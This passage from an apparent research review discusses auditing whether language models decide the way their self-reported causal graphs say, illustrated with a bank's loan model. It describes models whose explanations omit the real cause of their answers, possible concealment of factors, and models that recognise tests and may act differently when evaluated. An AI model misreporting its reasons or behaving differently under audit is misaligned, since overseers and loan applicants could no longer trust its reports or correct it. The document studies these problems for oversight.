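| **Postcode does not affect repayment** | The graph is right about borrowers and about the model | The graph is right about borrowers, but the model treats southerners differently for no good reason |
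| **Postcode affects repayment** | The graph is wrong about borrowers, but the bank can rely on it to predict the model's decisions | The graph is wrong about both, though the model's decisions may be accurate |

A bank that checked only accuracy could easily miss the bottom-right case, because using postcode could improve the model's predictions if factory closures in the South really made borrowers there less likely to repay. The bottom-left model might be less accurate, but its behaviour matches the graph it reports, and the bank could have legal reasons to prefer it.

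Querying decisions tests only the columns. To test the rows, the bank needs evidence about borrowers. Experiments would be best but are rarely possible, so Jahn and Janzing developed a score for checking a model's causal statements against observed correlations.

Suppose income, credit score and loan repayment all have correlations of 0.5 with one another. A language model states that raising income by one standard deviation raises credit score by 0.5 standard deviations and repayment by 0.5, and that raising credit score by one raises repayment by 0.5. Each statement on its own accounts for exactly one of the correlations. Together, they account for too much:

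1. Income's effect on repayment through credit score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its direct effect must be the other 0.25.
2. Income is therefore a common cause of credit score and repayment, which by itself would give them a correlation of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
3. Adding the stated effect of credit score on repayment makes 0.625, but the observed correlation is 0.5.

The statements can all be true only if some hidden factor contributes exactly −0.125. Jahn and Janzing consider this implausible, because including more variables should usually leave less for hidden factors to explain. Their score adds up, over all pairs of variables,

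(correlation left unexplained by the pair's own statement)² − (correlation left unexplained by the full graph)².

The audit score here is 0 − 0.125², or about −0.016. If the model had put the effect of credit score on repayment at one third, the full graph would have explained all three correlations, and the audit score would have been about +0.028. A negative audit score is evidence against the model's statements, but a positive one is inconclusive because a wrong set of statements can also be plausible.

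In simulations, most sets of true statements scored above zero, and the share with positive scores fell as the researchers added errors. They then asked language models to estimate the effects between seven variables, including literacy, income and life expectancy, using data from 179 countries. Many of the models had negative average scores, even though the prompts contained the correlations and randomly chosen effects scored above zero. More capable models tended to do better. The method assumes linear effects and needs a statement about every pair of variables, so it would suit a bank's numerical records better than a yes-or-no decision. It also doesn't use the model's decisions, so a high score would not be evidence that the model follows its graph.

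### What a failure shows

A failed audit supports a firmer conclusion than a passed one. If the edits were clean and the violation was too large to be chance, the model does not decide as it reported, at least on those inputs. The cause is less certain, because the model may have described how lenders usually decide, misjudged its own habits, or concealed a factor. None of the alternative explanations examined in *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* fully accounts for the violations there, but this doesn't show whether the misreporting was a mistake or concealment.

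### Can behaviour show that a model knows how it decides?

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that transcripts cannot show whether an explanation draws on the actual cause of a decision. The experiments added to multiple-choice questions a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer, but their explanations attributed it to the expert at most 6.4% of the time. The transcripts would look the same whether the process that wrote the explanations never used the sentence or used it without mentioning it.

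Examining the models' internal activity did not resolve the question. In Llama-3.2-3B, this activity almost perfectly encoded which answer the expert had supposedly chosen, and erasing that information slightly changed the model's predictions for the start of its explanation. But erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced a change 61 to 76% as large. A fourth model passed this kind of test on one measure, though the researcher's edits to its activity were larger than those in the control. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the connection is "not established", because the explanations might use the sentence in a way the tests did not cover.

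Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot reveal, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent something about those states, and not merely use them. They re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection:

- Models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so success did not require privileged access.
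- Researchers inserted a concept directly into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often did. But they also reported an insertion when the prompt merely told them they were obsessed with a concept. Given the option of reporting a manipulated prompt instead, neither could reliably tell the two apart.

The models in the second experiment may have noticed only that something was unusual. Even perfect accuracy would not prove introspection, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold.

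A loan model could pass its audit with a similar shortcut. It was trained on many descriptions of lending, and might report debt ratio and credit history because most lenders use them. If it also decides like most lenders, the report will be right. Mayne and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is common, since other models' explanations provided most of the benefit of a model's own.

Behavioural tests can rule out this particular shortcut, as Plunkett and colleagues did by choosing preferences at random. Singh and colleagues accept that these controls were strong, but note that the reports may still come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

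The contract view in *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* avoids the dispute because it concerns only how the model behaves. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a different postcode would have changed the decision, and we can find out by testing the model's behaviour. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* proves that the decision function in its system for clinical trials is self-faithful, so reversing the conditions reported as pivotal always reverses the decision. A system can therefore be accountable by design without introspection.

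The contract view seems right for decisions like those in the audit. Where the report comes from matters more when the bank wants to rely on the report elsewhere. If the report is right only because the model happens to follow common practice, an update that changes the model's decisions may leave the report unchanged. A report that draws on the same information as the decisions is more likely to change with them.

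### Comparing how a model decides and how it reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to detect this shared source directly. They call a report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They again used fictional characters with random preferences, and trained Qwen3-32B on choices but never on reports. Accurate self-reports emerged much later than good decisions. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

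The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights to each version and taught both the preferences of one new character. They repeated this for other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models decided well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every component of the added weights contributed to deciding and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, with a 95% interval for the difference from 0.16 to 0.36.

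The components also differed in location. In the faithful models, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of the network's 64 layers. In the unfaithful models, reporting relied most on layer 38 but deciding on layer 49. The researchers also switched on only the added weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights than the unfaithful models to recover a given share of the full effect.

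This is better evidence of grounding than any transcript, and it doesn't require understanding the report. But all the faithful models shared one starting point and all the unfaithful models shared another, so other differences between the starting points might explain some of the gap. The scores also overlap too much to classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", accurate without being grounded. A bank that can only send queries to a commercial model could not run the test.

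### Training models to explain themselves

Training can improve a model's explanations of its own behaviour, but it may also change that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B. They recorded how the model's answers changed when they removed a cue, such as a hint in a quiz question, then trained it to predict those changes. Its answers shifted during training, so some of the recorded changes no longer matched its behaviour.

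The model's explanations tended to follow its current behaviour instead of the labels. Where the two disagreed, the explanation matched current behaviour 79% of the time for quiz hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. This happened when the training also penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers, and the effect reversed without the penalty. In another experiment, the effect appeared only when at least about 70% of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. The researchers also found evidence that this agreement does not fully account for the effect.

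The model's answers and explanations seemed to share internal mechanisms. When the researchers altered its internal activity, the effects on its answers and the effects on its explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. After the model learned answers to nonsense questions, with no examples of how to explain them, 90.5% of its explanations of this new behaviour were correct.

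A bank could benefit from a model whose reports stay accurate through updates, but it would have to repeat the audit after such training because the training can change the model's answers. Even with the penalty, only about 86% of the model's quiz answers matched the original model's both with and without the hint. A model may also fail to report rare influences. The refusal data contained hardly any cases in which removing the cue led to a refusal, and the model never learned to predict one. Similarly, if postcode changed only one loan decision in a hundred, a model could learn to report that postcode never matters.

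It is also unclear whether the results extend to causal graphs. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single type of cue, but a graph covers many factors at once. Karvonen and colleagues trained on a much wider range of behaviour and had mixed results.

### Would the model decide differently in a test?

A model that recognises an audit might be more careful than usual. Models can often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. The evidence that this changes their behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for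 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

The closest evidence to a loan audit comes from studies of bias. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 between people requesting aid. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names, and $121 when they also differed in content, which disguised the test's purpose. The models may have recognised the first kind of prompt as a bias test, but they may also have split the money equally because the requests were otherwise identical.

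Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations. Their five models always ranked candidates as tied when they differed only in a name signalling race, but did the same for those who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the hobby and neighbourhood prompts were for, the models described them as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Prompts with otherwise identical candidates were therefore always recognisable as tests, so the study could not isolate the effect of recognition. When candidates also differed in quality, the models volunteered that it was a test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no significant racial disparity.

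It is therefore a conjecture that a model would follow its reported causal graph only when it recognised an audit. An auditor can make recognition less likely by putting each version of an application in a separate conversation and mixing the edited applications with ordinary ones. If recognition makes models more careful, it would hide violations more often than create them, so an auditor would have more reason to doubt a pass than a failure.
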